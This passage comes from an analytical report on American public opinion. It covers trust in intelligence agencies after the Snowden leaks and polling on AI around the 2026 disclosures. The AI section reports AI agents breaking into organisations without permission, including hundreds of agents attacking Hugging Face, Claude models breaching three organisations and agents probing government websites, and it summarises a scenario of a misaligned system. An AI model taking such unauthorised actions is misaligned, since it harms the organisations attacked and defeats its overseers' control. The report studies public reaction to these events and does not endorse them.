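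One person told Pew, "I don't search some things that I might have before." Another, who had changed nothing, said, "I forget that I might be monitored, to be honest." The second response seems to have been more common. There may also be no conflict to explain, if the leak had only a brief effect and the Boston bombing made it look longer in Penney's study. His data can't rule that out.

### Whether private caution puts pressure on officials

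Public pressure requires officials to expect consequences for ignoring the public, and neither kind of behaviour creates that expectation. Someone who avoids reading about dirty bombs makes no demand of Congress, and officials can't see that the person is avoiding the topic. Caution may weaken pressure if people feel they have dealt with the problem themselves, or if, as Penney feared, they become less informed about the policies they would need to debate.

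People's private caution could still influence officials through companies or the courts. Marthews and Tucker warned that worried users might move to search engines outside the United States, which would give American companies a reason to lobby for limits on surveillance. Preibusch's article contains little evidence of users leaving social media. Facebook reported that trust had declined but people used the site as often as before.

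People who challenge surveillance in court have to show that it harmed them. In February 2013, four months before the leak, the Supreme Court ruled in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* that fear of being monitored was not enough. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in March 2015, arguing that surveillance discouraged its readers, and a judge dismissed the case that October. Penney offered his results as objective evidence for such claims.

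The main legal change after the leak, the USA FREEDOM Act, came about through an expiring law and an appeals court's reading of it.

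## Trust in intelligence agencies over the following decade

A leak that puts little pressure on officials could still gradually lower trust in the agencies it exposed. The long-running ratings show little sign of this. The CIA's rating rose in the year and a half after Snowden's first disclosures. Pew did not ask about the NSA until four months after them. The largest shifts came years later and, where pollsters report them by party, mostly followed changes of president.

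### How pollsters ask about agencies

Gallup asks whether an agency is doing an excellent, good, only fair or poor job, and reports the share who say excellent or good. Pew asks whether people's overall opinion of it is very favourable, mostly favourable, mostly unfavourable or very unfavourable. Someone who thinks the CIA does an "only fair" job may still have a mostly favourable opinion of it, so Gallup's figures tend to be lower. In August 2025 Americans rated 13 of 16 agencies more favourably than unfavourably, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound as Democrats' Views Shift More* (2025). A month later the Postal Service was the only one of Gallup's 17 agencies that a majority rated positively, as Government Executive (2025) reported.

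As with the NSA polls of 2013, job ratings and favourability ratings can't be joined into one trend. About 30% gave the CIA a positive job rating in Gallup's poll of September 2025. In April 2026, 45% of 1,516 registered voters had a favourable opinion of it, according to The Argument (2026), and in early June 46% of 1,079 likely voters did, according to Rasmussen Reports' *46% View CIA Favorably* (2026). Rasmussen's figure was 48% in 2023, so on its question the CIA's standing had hardly moved. The gap of about 15 points between Gallup's figure and the later ones is therefore not good evidence of a recovery.

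Pew's percentages from 2023 onward are not directly comparable with its earlier ones. It asked about agencies by telephone until 2020 and mostly online from 2023, when it began offering a "not sure" option that telephone respondents had to volunteer. A very large change in the gap between the parties still probably reflects some real change in opinion.

### Ratings before and after June 2013

Gallup's series is the best test of whether the leaks lowered ratings, because it includes a survey from 20–21 May 2013, two weeks before the *Guardian*'s first story. Gallup (2024) gives every reading up to 2024. The last column of the table averages the ratings of the seven other agencies that Gallup asked about in every survey from 2009 to 2024, including NASA, the tax service (IRS) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

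| Percentage rating the agency excellent or good | CIA | FBI | Average of seven other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | 45 | 53 | – |
| July 2009 | 47 | 58 | 45 |
| May 2013 | 40 | 55 | 42 |
| November 2014 | 49 | 59 | 45 |
| December 2017 | 57 | 58 | 52 |
| April 2019 | 60 | 57 | 51 |
| September 2021 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| September 2022 | 52 | 50 | 40 |
| September 2023 | 46 | 46 | 39 |
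| September 2024 | 40 | 41 | 36 |
| September 2025 | 30 | 36–42 | – |

In 2024 Gallup asked about 700 people about each agency, with a margin of error of 5 points, so a change between two such polls must exceed about 7 points to be statistically significant. If the earlier margins were similar, the CIA's 9-point rise from May 2013 to November 2014 was significant, but the FBI's 4-point rise could be chance. The other agencies rose by 3 points on average, so neither the CIA nor the FBI lost ground against the rest of government during this period, which included most of the Snowden stories.

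The earlier leaks had no clear effect either. The CIA's rating was about the same in 2009 as in 2003, although the Abu Ghraib photographs and the first NSA stories came out in between. It then fell 7 points by May 2013, a period that included the WikiLeaks releases, but that fall is borderline statistically significant. NASA's rating fell 16 points over the same four years without any leak. The WikiLeaks files also came from the Army and the State Department, so the CIA's rating would be a poor measure of their effect.

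Opinion of the Defense Department is a better place to look for the effect of Abu Ghraib. Pew found that 76% viewed the department favourably in October 1997 and 56% in late October 2005, the lowest reading in Pew's own polls. But those two polls were eight years apart, and by the second the war in Iraq was going badly. The rating had recovered to 67% by March 2010.

Gallup's list does not include the NSA, the agency Snowden exposed. Pew Research Center first asked about it on 9–13 October 2013, four months after the leak, and found that 54% viewed it favourably and 35% unfavourably (*Trust in Government Nears Record Low*, 2013). In January 2015 the figures were 51% and 37% (*Most View the CDC Favorably; VA's Image Slips*, 2015). Pew put the question to about 750 people each time, so a change of less than about 6 points could be due to chance. The NSA's rating therefore showed no clear change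 over those 15 months, while reporters kept publishing from Snowden's documents.

Nobody knows whether the NSA's rating had fallen before October 2013. The agency ranked eleventh of the 13 that Pew asked about, ahead of the Department of Education and the IRS, and a fall that summer might explain its low position. But secretive agencies may get modest ratings at any time. For example, the CIA's favourable rating was 52% in 2010, before any of the WikiLeaks releases.

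Pew's question can detect the effect of a scandal. In 2014 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) came under heavy criticism for delays in treating patients, and its head lost his job. Between the same two surveys, the VA's favourable rating fell from 68% to 52%. It dropped by 23 points among Republicans, 20 among Democrats and 29 among college graduates. If the later Snowden stories had lowered the NSA's rating even half as much, Pew would probably have seen it. However, veterans and their families deal with the VA directly, while hardly anyone has knowingly dealt with the NSA.

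### The CIA and the Senate's report on interrogation

The Senate committee published the summary of its report on the CIA's interrogations in December 2014, in the middle of the period when people might look for a delayed effect from Snowden's leaks. Pew Research Center asked about the CIA a month later, for the first time since March 2010.

| Opinion of the CIA | March 2010 | January 2015 |
|---|---|---|
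| All adults: favourable / unfavourable | 52% / 21% | 54% / 33% |
| Republicans | 61% / 20% | 64% / 29% |
| Democrats | 55% / 16% | 46% / 40% |
| Independents | 49% / 23% | 56% / 31% |

Overall favourability did not change, but unfavourable opinion rose by 12 points, and by 24 among Democrats. Most of the rise among Democrats seems to have come from people who previously had no view. The share of Democrats who gave no opinion fell from 29% to 14%, which accounts for 15 of the 24 points, and a fall in favourable opinion accounts for the other 9. These are net figures, so some people may have moved in other ways.

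The Senate report is the most obvious cause, since Democrats on the committee wrote it and Republicans disputed it. But nearly five years separate the two surveys, a period that also included the WikiLeaks releases, Snowden's leaks and a long argument about drone strikes. Pew has no survey from the autumn of 2014 that would isolate the report's effect. Gallup polled in November 2014, a month before publication, but used the other question, so its result can't serve as a baseline.

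Measuring from 2010 also makes the change look larger than it was. Unfavourable opinion of the CIA was 32% in February 1998 and 33% in June 1999, the same as in 2015. In 2010, unusually, a quarter of the public couldn't rate the agency. The report may have returned criticism to its earlier level and concentrated it in one party.

An older scandal seems to have had a clearer effect on overall opinion. The polling firm Roper asked a comparable question and found that favourable opinion of the CIA fell from 61% in August 1986 to 52% in August 1987, while unfavourable opinion rose from 26% to 38%. Between the two polls, a Lebanese magazine exposed the Reagan administration's secret sale of arms to Iran, in which the CIA took part, and Congress held televised hearings. The effect of the leak can't be separated from that of the hearings, and Roper's ratings also moved by 8 points between 1985 and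 1986 without a scandal of that size.

By 2015 the CIA was the only one of Pew's eight agencies that Republicans liked better than Democrats did, even though a Democrat was president. In contrast, 58% of Democrats viewed the NSA favourably, compared with 47% of Republicans. The Christian Science Monitor's *In post-Snowden era, NSA maintains surprisingly favorable image* suggested that this gap might reflect which party held the presidency, but noted that the CIA's ran the other way. So the president's party can't be the whole explanation. Older loyalties also mattered, as Republicans had defended the CIA's interrogations more firmly than Democrats had.

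### The FBI and the Russia investigation

In 2016 the FBI began investigating whether Donald Trump's campaign had cooperated with Russia. A special counsel took over the inquiry in 2017, and Trump, by then president, repeatedly attacked the bureau over it. If people simply trust agencies run by a president of their own party, Republicans' opinion of the FBI should have improved in 2017.

Republicans cooled towards the FBI while it was investigating Trump, but warmed to most of the rest of the government he led. A Pew survey of 1,009 adults on 7–11 February 2018 found the FBI's favourable rating at 66%, little changed in a year, according to Security Magazine. The rating was 78% among Democrats and 55% among Republicans (both groups including people who leaned towards the party), a wider gap than at any time in the previous seven years. Pacific Standard's *A Pew Survey Shows Most Americans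 Hold Favorable Views of Federal Agencies* reported that the gap had narrowed considerably for other agencies because Republicans had become more positive about them.

The fall did not last. Pew surveyed 2,004 adults in September 2019 and found that majorities in both parties had a favourable opinion of the FBI. Pew described a rebound among Republicans, as quoted by beSpacific. Trump was president throughout, so a change of president cannot explain the fall or the recovery. A more likely reason for the recovery is that the special counsel had finished his work that spring. This is one of the clearest cases in the ratings of people following a party cue, in this case from a president attacking his own government.

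The Russia investigation had almost no effect on the FBI's overall national rating in Gallup polls, which was 59% in 2014, 58% in 2017 and 57% in 2019. Over the same years the CIA's rating rose by 11 points to 60%, the highest in the series, although Trump had publicly quarrelled with the intelligence agencies over their finding that Russia interfered in the 2016 election.

### The falls of 2021 and 2025

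The largest fall in the CIA's rating came between April 2019 and September 2021, from 60% to 41%. The FBI's rating fell from 57% to 44% in the same period. Eight agencies' ratings fell by double digits, which Gallup interpreted as a broad decline in trust in government, according to Federal Times' *Public warms to FBI, CIA, remains cool to other agencies, Gallup says*. The ratings of the seven other agencies in the table fell by 8 points on average, so a general decline might account for nearly half of the CIA's 19-point fall and more than half of the FBI's 13-point fall.

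Something else must explain the rest, probably not a leak, since none in those years was on the scale of Snowden's. Gallup interviewed people in September 2021, a few weeks after the Taliban took Kabul far sooner than American officials had publicly predicted, and some may have blamed the CIA. By September 2022 the CIA had regained 11 points, while most of the other agencies had not recovered. It had correctly warned the previous winter that Russia would invade Ukraine. Both events fit the timing, but no pollster asked people for their reasons. Joe Biden had also replaced Trump in January 2021, and Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports that the two parties' ratings shifted in opposite directions afterward, as they had during Trump's first presidency. By 2023 Democrats rated 15 of 16 agencies more positively than Republicans did, according to Gallup's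 *Government Agency Ratings Remain Largely Negative* (2023).

Opinion shifted again when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Pew Research Center has the fullest record, which is for the FBI. Its *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (2026) reports the latest results, from a survey of 5,062 adults on 28 September–4 October 2026.

| Favourable opinion of the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
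| All adults | 52% | 51% | 48% | 48% |
| Republicans and leaners | 38% | 37% | 54% | 62% |
| Democrats and leaners | 65% | 66% | 45% | 38% |

Between 2024 and 2026, favourable opinion of the FBI rose by 25 points among Republicans and fell by 28 among Democrats. These changes largely cancelled out in the total, which fell by only 3 points. Favourable opinion of the CIA changed much less between 2010 and 2015, by 3 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats.

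Gallup found the same reversal, with an even larger fall among Democrats. In September 2024, 67% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans gave the FBI a positive job rating. A year later, about 23% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans did. The 2025 figures include independents who lean towards a party and the 2024 figures don't, but that could explain only a small part of the changes.

The CIA's positive rating fell 10 points in 2025, to about 30%, and most of the drop must have come from Democrats. In 2024, 57% of Democrats rated the agency positively, compared with 27% of Republicans. Gallup says that Republicans rated nearly all agencies more positively in 2025. If Republicans' view of the CIA did not worsen, and if Democrats and those who lean Democratic make up about half the public, the Democrats' rating must have fallen by about 20 points to lower the total by 10.

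These swings don't cancel out over time. Trump was president in both 2019 and 2025, but of the agencies Gallup asked about in both years, Republicans had become more positive about only one, the Department of Homeland Security, and Democrats had become less positive about all of them. With each change of president, the winning side's ratings seem to rise, but to a lower peak than after the previous change.

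The party swings may reflect more than people's views of the president. Trump replaced the FBI's leadership in 2025 and changed its priorities, so Democrats and Republicans may have been responding to those changes. Gallup's poll that September also overlapped with the FBI's part in catching the man who killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, which may have helped the bureau among Republicans.

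### Trust in the government as a whole

The claim that the leaks lowered trust in government appeared early. In September, The Washington Times (2013) reported on a George Washington University telephone survey of 800 registered voters. More than 33% had little or no confidence in federal civilian employees, up from 23% in 2011 and 21% in 2009. The researchers thought the NSA disclosures might be one cause, along with the news that the IRS had singled out conservative groups for extra scrutiny.

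The IRS story is a strong rival explanation. In May 2013, before the Snowden leaks, Gallup's rating of the IRS was already 27%, down from 40% in 2009. In a Pew survey that October, 62% of the public had a favourable opinion of federal workers and 29% had an unfavourable one. Among Democrats, 79% had a favourable opinion, compared with 46% of Republicans, as one would expect if opinion followed the president's party.

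The share of people who trusted "the government in Washington" to do what is right always or most of the time fell from 26% in January 2013 to 19% in October. Pew ran its October survey during a partial government shutdown, just before Congress ended a fight over the debt limit. The share had also been 19% in August 2011, after an earlier debt-limit fight and before Snowden's leak. It was back to 24% by February 2014, soon after approval of the NSA's data collection had reached its lowest point. If the leak had caused the fall, trust should have stayed down while opinion of the programme was at its worst.

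General distrust of the government is older than any of these leaks. The share of Americans who trusted the government fell from 40% in February 2000 to 36% in March 2004 and 22% in March 2010, four months before the Afghan war logs came out. It was 17% in 2019, according to The Fiscal Times, which noted that Americans still had good opinions of most individual agencies, including the FBI. People can distrust "the government" because of Congress and the president and still think well of its employees.

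Distrust of the government also depends on who is in power. In a Gallup poll of 1,000 adults in May and June 2026, about 90% said that corruption was widespread in the government, the highest share since the question began in 2006. Among Democrats, the share rose from 57% in 2024, under Biden, to 76% in 2025 and 91% in 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أميركا المنقسمة تتفق على شيء واحد* (2026). If a leak had embarrassed the government in 2025 or 2026, it could easily have been blamed for a fall in trust that was happening anyway.

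### Agencies, programmes and records

Approval of the NSA's data collection fell by 8 points in the seven months after the leak, but in January 2015 about half the public still viewed the agency favourably. People evidently judged the programme and the agency separately, and young people did so most sharply. In June 2013 those under 30 were the most likely to say that Snowden's leak served the public interest, and in January 2015 they were also the most favourable to the NSA (61%, compared with 40% of people aged 65 and over). Some may have welcomed the leak as a correction to an agency they basically supported. Others may have had only a vague idea of what the NSA was; young people also rated the IRS and the VA more highly than older people did.

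*Americans' Attitudes About Privacy, Security and Surveillance* (Madden and Rainie, 2015) reports a Pew survey of 498 adults in August 2014, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. Only 6% were very confident that government agencies could keep their records private and secure, and another 25% were somewhat confident. The figures were the same for landline telephone companies and slightly higher for credit card companies (9% and 29%). Most respondents (76%) were not confident that online advertisers could do this.

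Pew asked whether agencies could protect records, so the 31% partly reflects opinions of their competence, not just of the NSA. Hackers had broken into several large retailers and a health insurer in those years, and someone who trusted the government's motives could still expect it to lose the files. Low confidence in advertisers and telephone companies also suggests a general worry about data. People who had heard a lot about the government's monitoring were less confident in many of these institutions, including the phone companies, but people who already worried about their data were probably more likely to follow the story. Pew has no figure from before June 2013, so it can't show that confidence fell.

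In the same survey, 65% thought there were not adequate limits on the telephone and internet data the government could collect, as did 74% of those who had heard a lot. A person could hold that view and still have a favourable opinion of the NSA, since Congress and the courts were responsible for setting the limits.

In the most recent poll, trust in the NSA was modest, but the agency's ratings were no worse overall than those of the CIA and FBI. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) asked 1,063 adult citizens from its opt-in panel on 9–11 February how trustworthy they considered 25 agencies. For the NSA, 29% said trustworthy, 29% untrustworthy and 29% neither, and 13% didn't know. The CIA had 26% trustworthy and 37% untrustworthy, and the FBI 33% and 35%. YouGov's question offers a middle answer, so its figures can't be compared with Pew's 51% from 2015. But nearly 13 years after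 Snowden's leaks, the public trusted the NSA slightly more than the CIA, which was not the main subject of his documents.

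## Polls on AI around the disclosures of 2026

Between July and September 2026 Americans learned that AI systems had broken into the computers of several organisations without permission. These disclosures came closer than any earlier event to testing how the public responds to evidence of dangerous AI. Polls suggest that they had little effect on opinion. Expectations of harm had risen sharply before July and then held steady, most people already wanted stricter rules, and hardly anyone named AI as the country's most important problem.

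### The incidents and how they became public

Most of the damaging information came from the companies themselves, so it counts as official disclosure rather than leaking:

- 16 July: Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems on 11–13 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had probably done it, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Official disclosure.
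- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests, in incidents going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Official disclosure.
- 26 August: OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on the July attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Official disclosure, with independent investigation.
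- September: Google confirmed an incident after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Press report first, then official confirmation.
- About 25 September: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, and within hours it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. Official disclosure.
- 28 September: the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Press report.

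The year's incidents also included a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but American polls are unlikely to show its effect.

The report on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a leak, but it was about a company's decision to hold a model back, which some readers may have found reassuring. The year 2026 is therefore better evidence of how people react when companies admit failures than of how they would react if an insider exposed a danger that a company had hidden. A company that discloses a failure itself can choose the timing and announce a remedy at the same time.

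Polls from late September or October were taken after all or nearly all of these events, and after company heads publicly called for a slowdown, so they can't separate the effects of individual incidents.

### Questions asked on both sides of July

The clearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Its *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55% of 1,397 adults interviewed on 19–23 March expected more harm and 34% expected more good. The follow-up, published on 30 September under the same main title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports 53% expecting more harm and 34% more good.

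The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was similar, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 4.7 points, so the 2-point fall is not evidence that opinion changed. The share expecting more harm had already risen 11 points, from 44% in April 2025 to 55%, before any of the incidents on the list became public.

That result has two weaknesses as a measure of the disclosures' effect. The phrase "day-to-day lives" brings to mind AI at work or on a phone, and a person could be alarmed that agents had attacked a company without changing what they expect from those uses. The six-month gap could also hide a short-lived change. After the Abu Ghraib photographs, opinion of how the war was going fell and recovered in about five weeks, and a similar dip and recovery in late July and August 2026 would not show up in Quinnipiac's figures.

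Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, reported in October 2026 that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up 6 points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). If both polls had about 1,000 respondents, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4.4 points, so the rise is probably real. But ten months passed between the polls, and other worries about AI were growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. Fear for jobs, rather than the disclosures, could have produced the whole increase in support for regulation.

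Two other surveys repeated their questions too far apart to link any change in opinion to a few weeks in the summer. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 46% of respondents in August were confident AI would act in the public interest, about the same as in late 2024. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly four in ten adults in the annual Gallup and Bentley University survey said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, which Gallup described as "not a large decline".

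Pew has the best long series on AI, but its latest survey was just too early to show any effect of the disclosures. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) appeared in September, but its latest figure, 52% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, comes from June. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that the June survey questioned 3,488 adults on 22–28 June. The attack on Hugging Face began 13 days later. The share had been 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. If Pew asks again in 2027 and the figure is outside that range, the disclosures will be one possible reason. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) also repeated some of its AI questions in February–March and June–July 2026, too early to register most of the disclosures.

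Other surveys look like before-and-after evidence but are not. The following pairs would each give a different answer about the summer:

- In May, 71% of Americans told the Economist/YouGov poll that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September 64% said so in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, which Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes. Joined together, the two would suggest that the disclosures calmed people down.
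- Between 29 May and 3 June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported. In October 33% of adults saw a "high risk" of extinction in an ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Joined together, these would suggest that people became more afraid.

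In both cases the pollster, the wording and sometimes the population changed. Quinnipiac's September question about extinction shows how much wording matters. It asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. That is more than twice the share who saw a high risk, but someone can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely.

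Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported in October, after three months of disclosures, that AI had entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey of fears for the first time. AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh. However, Chapman collected the answers in the spring, before the disclosures began.

No published poll seems to give the share of Americans who had heard about the attack on Hugging Face or Anthropic's disclosure. In June 2013, Pew had a figure for awareness of the NSA's data collection within eleven days of the first Snowden story. Without a similar figure, Quinnipiac's flat result could mean that people heard about the incidents and kept their opinions, or that many never heard about them. A leak would have a better chance of changing opinions in the second case, because a dramatic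 story could still reach people who had missed the company statements.

One result in the ABC poll hints that the public had noticed the disclosures. Respondents rated several possible harms from AI, and the largest share (73%) called AI hacking secure computer systems a high risk, ahead of the loss of many jobs (65%). The companies had been disclosing that kind of harm since July. But the poll has no earlier reading for comparison, and people have heard about hackers for decades, so the worry may predate the disclosures.

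### What people want done

Support for safety rules was already so high before the incidents that it had little room to grow. In an earlier survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The questions differ, so the 6-point gap is not evidence of a trend, but the polls found large majorities both before and after a swarm of agents attacked a company.

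*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of voters that the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, ran on 10–11 June. When shown pairs of policies, voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, and the least popular proposal was to stop states from making their own AI laws. The institute chose the alternatives, so the ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, but it agrees with what university and media pollsters found.

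Support for a pause depends on what the pause involves. Quinnipiac offered four options in September, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov polled on 16–18 September wanted to stop AI completely. The two results are compatible because a temporary halt is a milder demand than a permanent one. Most people in the CBS poll wanted slower development and also thought the United States had to build AI faster than China. People who hold both views may stop supporting a slowdown if an official says China would gain from it, as President Trump argues.

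In an earlier poll for CBS News, on 13–15 May, YouGov asked 2,064 adults about AI. Most expected it to reduce the number of jobs, and in September CBS News called the worry about jobs long-standing.

Part of the demand for action has little to do with dangerous systems. In March, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported it. Among opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. By October, about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country. Officials could respond to public anger about AI by restricting data centres, which could please most voters without changing how companies handle their most capable models.

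### How much AI matters to voters

AI differs most in salience from the issues that have moved Congress. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports monthly answers to an open question about the country's biggest problem. It has no category for AI, and the nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, received less than 0.5% in May, June and July 2026 and 1% in August and September. Gallup (2026) ran the July survey from the 1st to the 19th, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before it ended, so the August survey is the first conducted entirely after the disclosure.

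The apparent rise is not meaningful, because with around 1,000 interviews the difference between just under 0.5% and 1% is a handful of people, and the category had also reached 1% in April. Some people who worry about AI may have answered "unemployment" instead, but only 1% gave that answer in September, so the total would have been 2% even if all of them had meant AI. In the same survey, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration.

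Jain's poll, taken before the incidents, shows the same pattern more sharply. Only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, although 27% thought it likely to end humanity. About 2% of voters did both, since 25% held that belief without ranking AI as a top issue. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction therefore ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). Rounding makes these numbers rough, but voters who believed AI would probably kill everyone appear to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority.

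One explanation is that people say "likely" to a pollster without having thought much about it, as Zaller's account of survey answers would predict. Another is that they believe it but see nothing a politician could do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control AI (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Leaked documents that made the danger concrete might change the minds of people with weakly held opinions, but they would have little effect on people who already believe the worst and feel helpless.

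More people rate AI as important when the question mentions it. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government. They were rating goals within AI policy, so the result doesn't show whether they consider AI more important than the cost of living. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI, though they ranked inflation and the economy higher.

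### Where the parties stand

Concern about AI began to follow party lines before the disclosures. In Pew's series, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, compared with 49% and 56% in June 2026. As with surveillance, the parties switched places while the national figure stayed the same, at 52% in both years. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans, but hardly changed among moderates in either party.

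Rutgers surveys found the same partisan reversal on a different question. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Trump returned to office between the two surveys, and in both series his supporters became more comfortable with AI and his opponents less comfortable. People may have been following their political leaders, or their views may have depended on whether they trusted the government that oversees the AI companies. The polls do not distinguish between these explanations.

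| Percentage who gave each answer in 2026 | Month | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | March | 49 | 28 | Quinnipiac University |
| More concerned than excited | June | 56 | 49 | Pew Research Center |
| AI should be strictly regulated | August | 62 | 57 | Rutgers University |
| AI is developing too fast | September | 76 | 54 | Labow |
| AI is bad for society | October | 63 | 47 | The Pulse of NH |
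| High risk of human extinction | October | 40 | 24 | The Pulse of NH |
| Want more regulation of AI | October | 74 | 61 | Navigator Research |

Republicans and Democrats differ more about how worrying AI is than about whether to regulate it. Majorities of both want rules, and the gaps between them are 5 and 13 points on the two questions about regulation, compared with 16 to 22 points on most questions about concern. Pew found a smaller gap on concern, 7 points, perhaps because its question has a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 40% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats chose. CBS reported that views did not closely follow partisanship.

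Neither party has gained much from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### The leak in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, contains the most detailed prediction of how the public would react to an AI leak. In the scenario, researchers at an invented company, OpenBrain, find signs that their most advanced system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October 2027 someone leaks an internal memo about this to the *New York Times*. A huge backlash follows, Congress subpoenas officials and executives, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

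That number is directly comparable with Gallup's. In September 2026 it would have put AI second on Gallup's list, behind the government and ahead of inflation, and it is about 20 times the share that named technology of any kind. The summer's disclosures, which included agents attacking a real company and a pause in training at OpenAI, did not bring the share naming technology close to that level.

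The forecast isn't absurd, however. Mentions of disaster relief rose almost as steeply within a month after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010, and mentions of terrorism rose even more in the year that ended with the San Bernardino attack. Numbers like 20% do occur, but people had watched oil flow into the sea for weeks in the first case and seen people killed in the second. A memo would have to cause a similar rise without pictures or victims.

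The imagined leak would also be more alarming than the real events of 2026. It reveals a system the public had not heard of, which could reportedly help make biological weapons and replace most office workers, and it shows that the company's own staff believed the system was out of control. In the scenario, AI has already taken many jobs by then. A reader who finds the 20% plausible could fairly reply that the events of 2026 gave the public much less cause for alarm.

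*AI 2027* splits into two endings after the leak. In one, a committee of government and company officials carries on with the system, and in the other it slows down. The public reaction is the same up to the split, so 20% salience is compatible with either ending, and the scenario does not predict that public pressure would decide between them. The 20% figure also describes a single month. Concern about the oil spill had dropped by more than half in Gallup's next survey, and officials who expect concern about AI to fade the same way have a reason to wait.

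### Why pressure might last, and why it might not

Advocates of a pause expect more incidents, each renewing the alarm. In a video reported by Common Dreams, one of them said recent whistleblower warnings showed that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and asked the federal government to stop work on new models and data centres. A series of dramatic events could keep restarting Downs's cycle. But after six disclosures in eleven weeks in 2026, Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm was where it had been in March, and in 2013 new Snowden stories revived searches only briefly. Advocates can answer that none of the 2026 incidents visibly harmed ordinary people, and that one that did would be a different kind of event.

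Jobs give people a personal stake in AI that they lacked in Abu Ghraib and the war logs. In June 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Downs thought an issue was likely to fade if it hurt only a minority, and a threat to employment in general does not fit that description. But in March Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, noted that people were more worried about the labour market than about their own work. Among employed adults, 30% were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, but 69% were not. A laid-off worker may also want retraining or a ban on replacing staff, and neither would make a dangerous system safer. However, CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, so worries about jobs and safety may reinforce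 each other.

The AI Policy Institute argues that AI has no settled party line. It calls partisan differences on AI safety "negligible" and concludes that a majority for mandatory standards already exists. Polls on regulation mostly support the institute's claim, but Pew's figures show that it is out of date on concern about AI, where the parties now differ. That division could spread to regulation if leaders turn the issue into a test of loyalty. The lack of a party line may also weaken pressure on politicians, because voters who trust neither party on AI have no obvious way to reward one for acting, and a politician who ignores them loses few votes to the other party.

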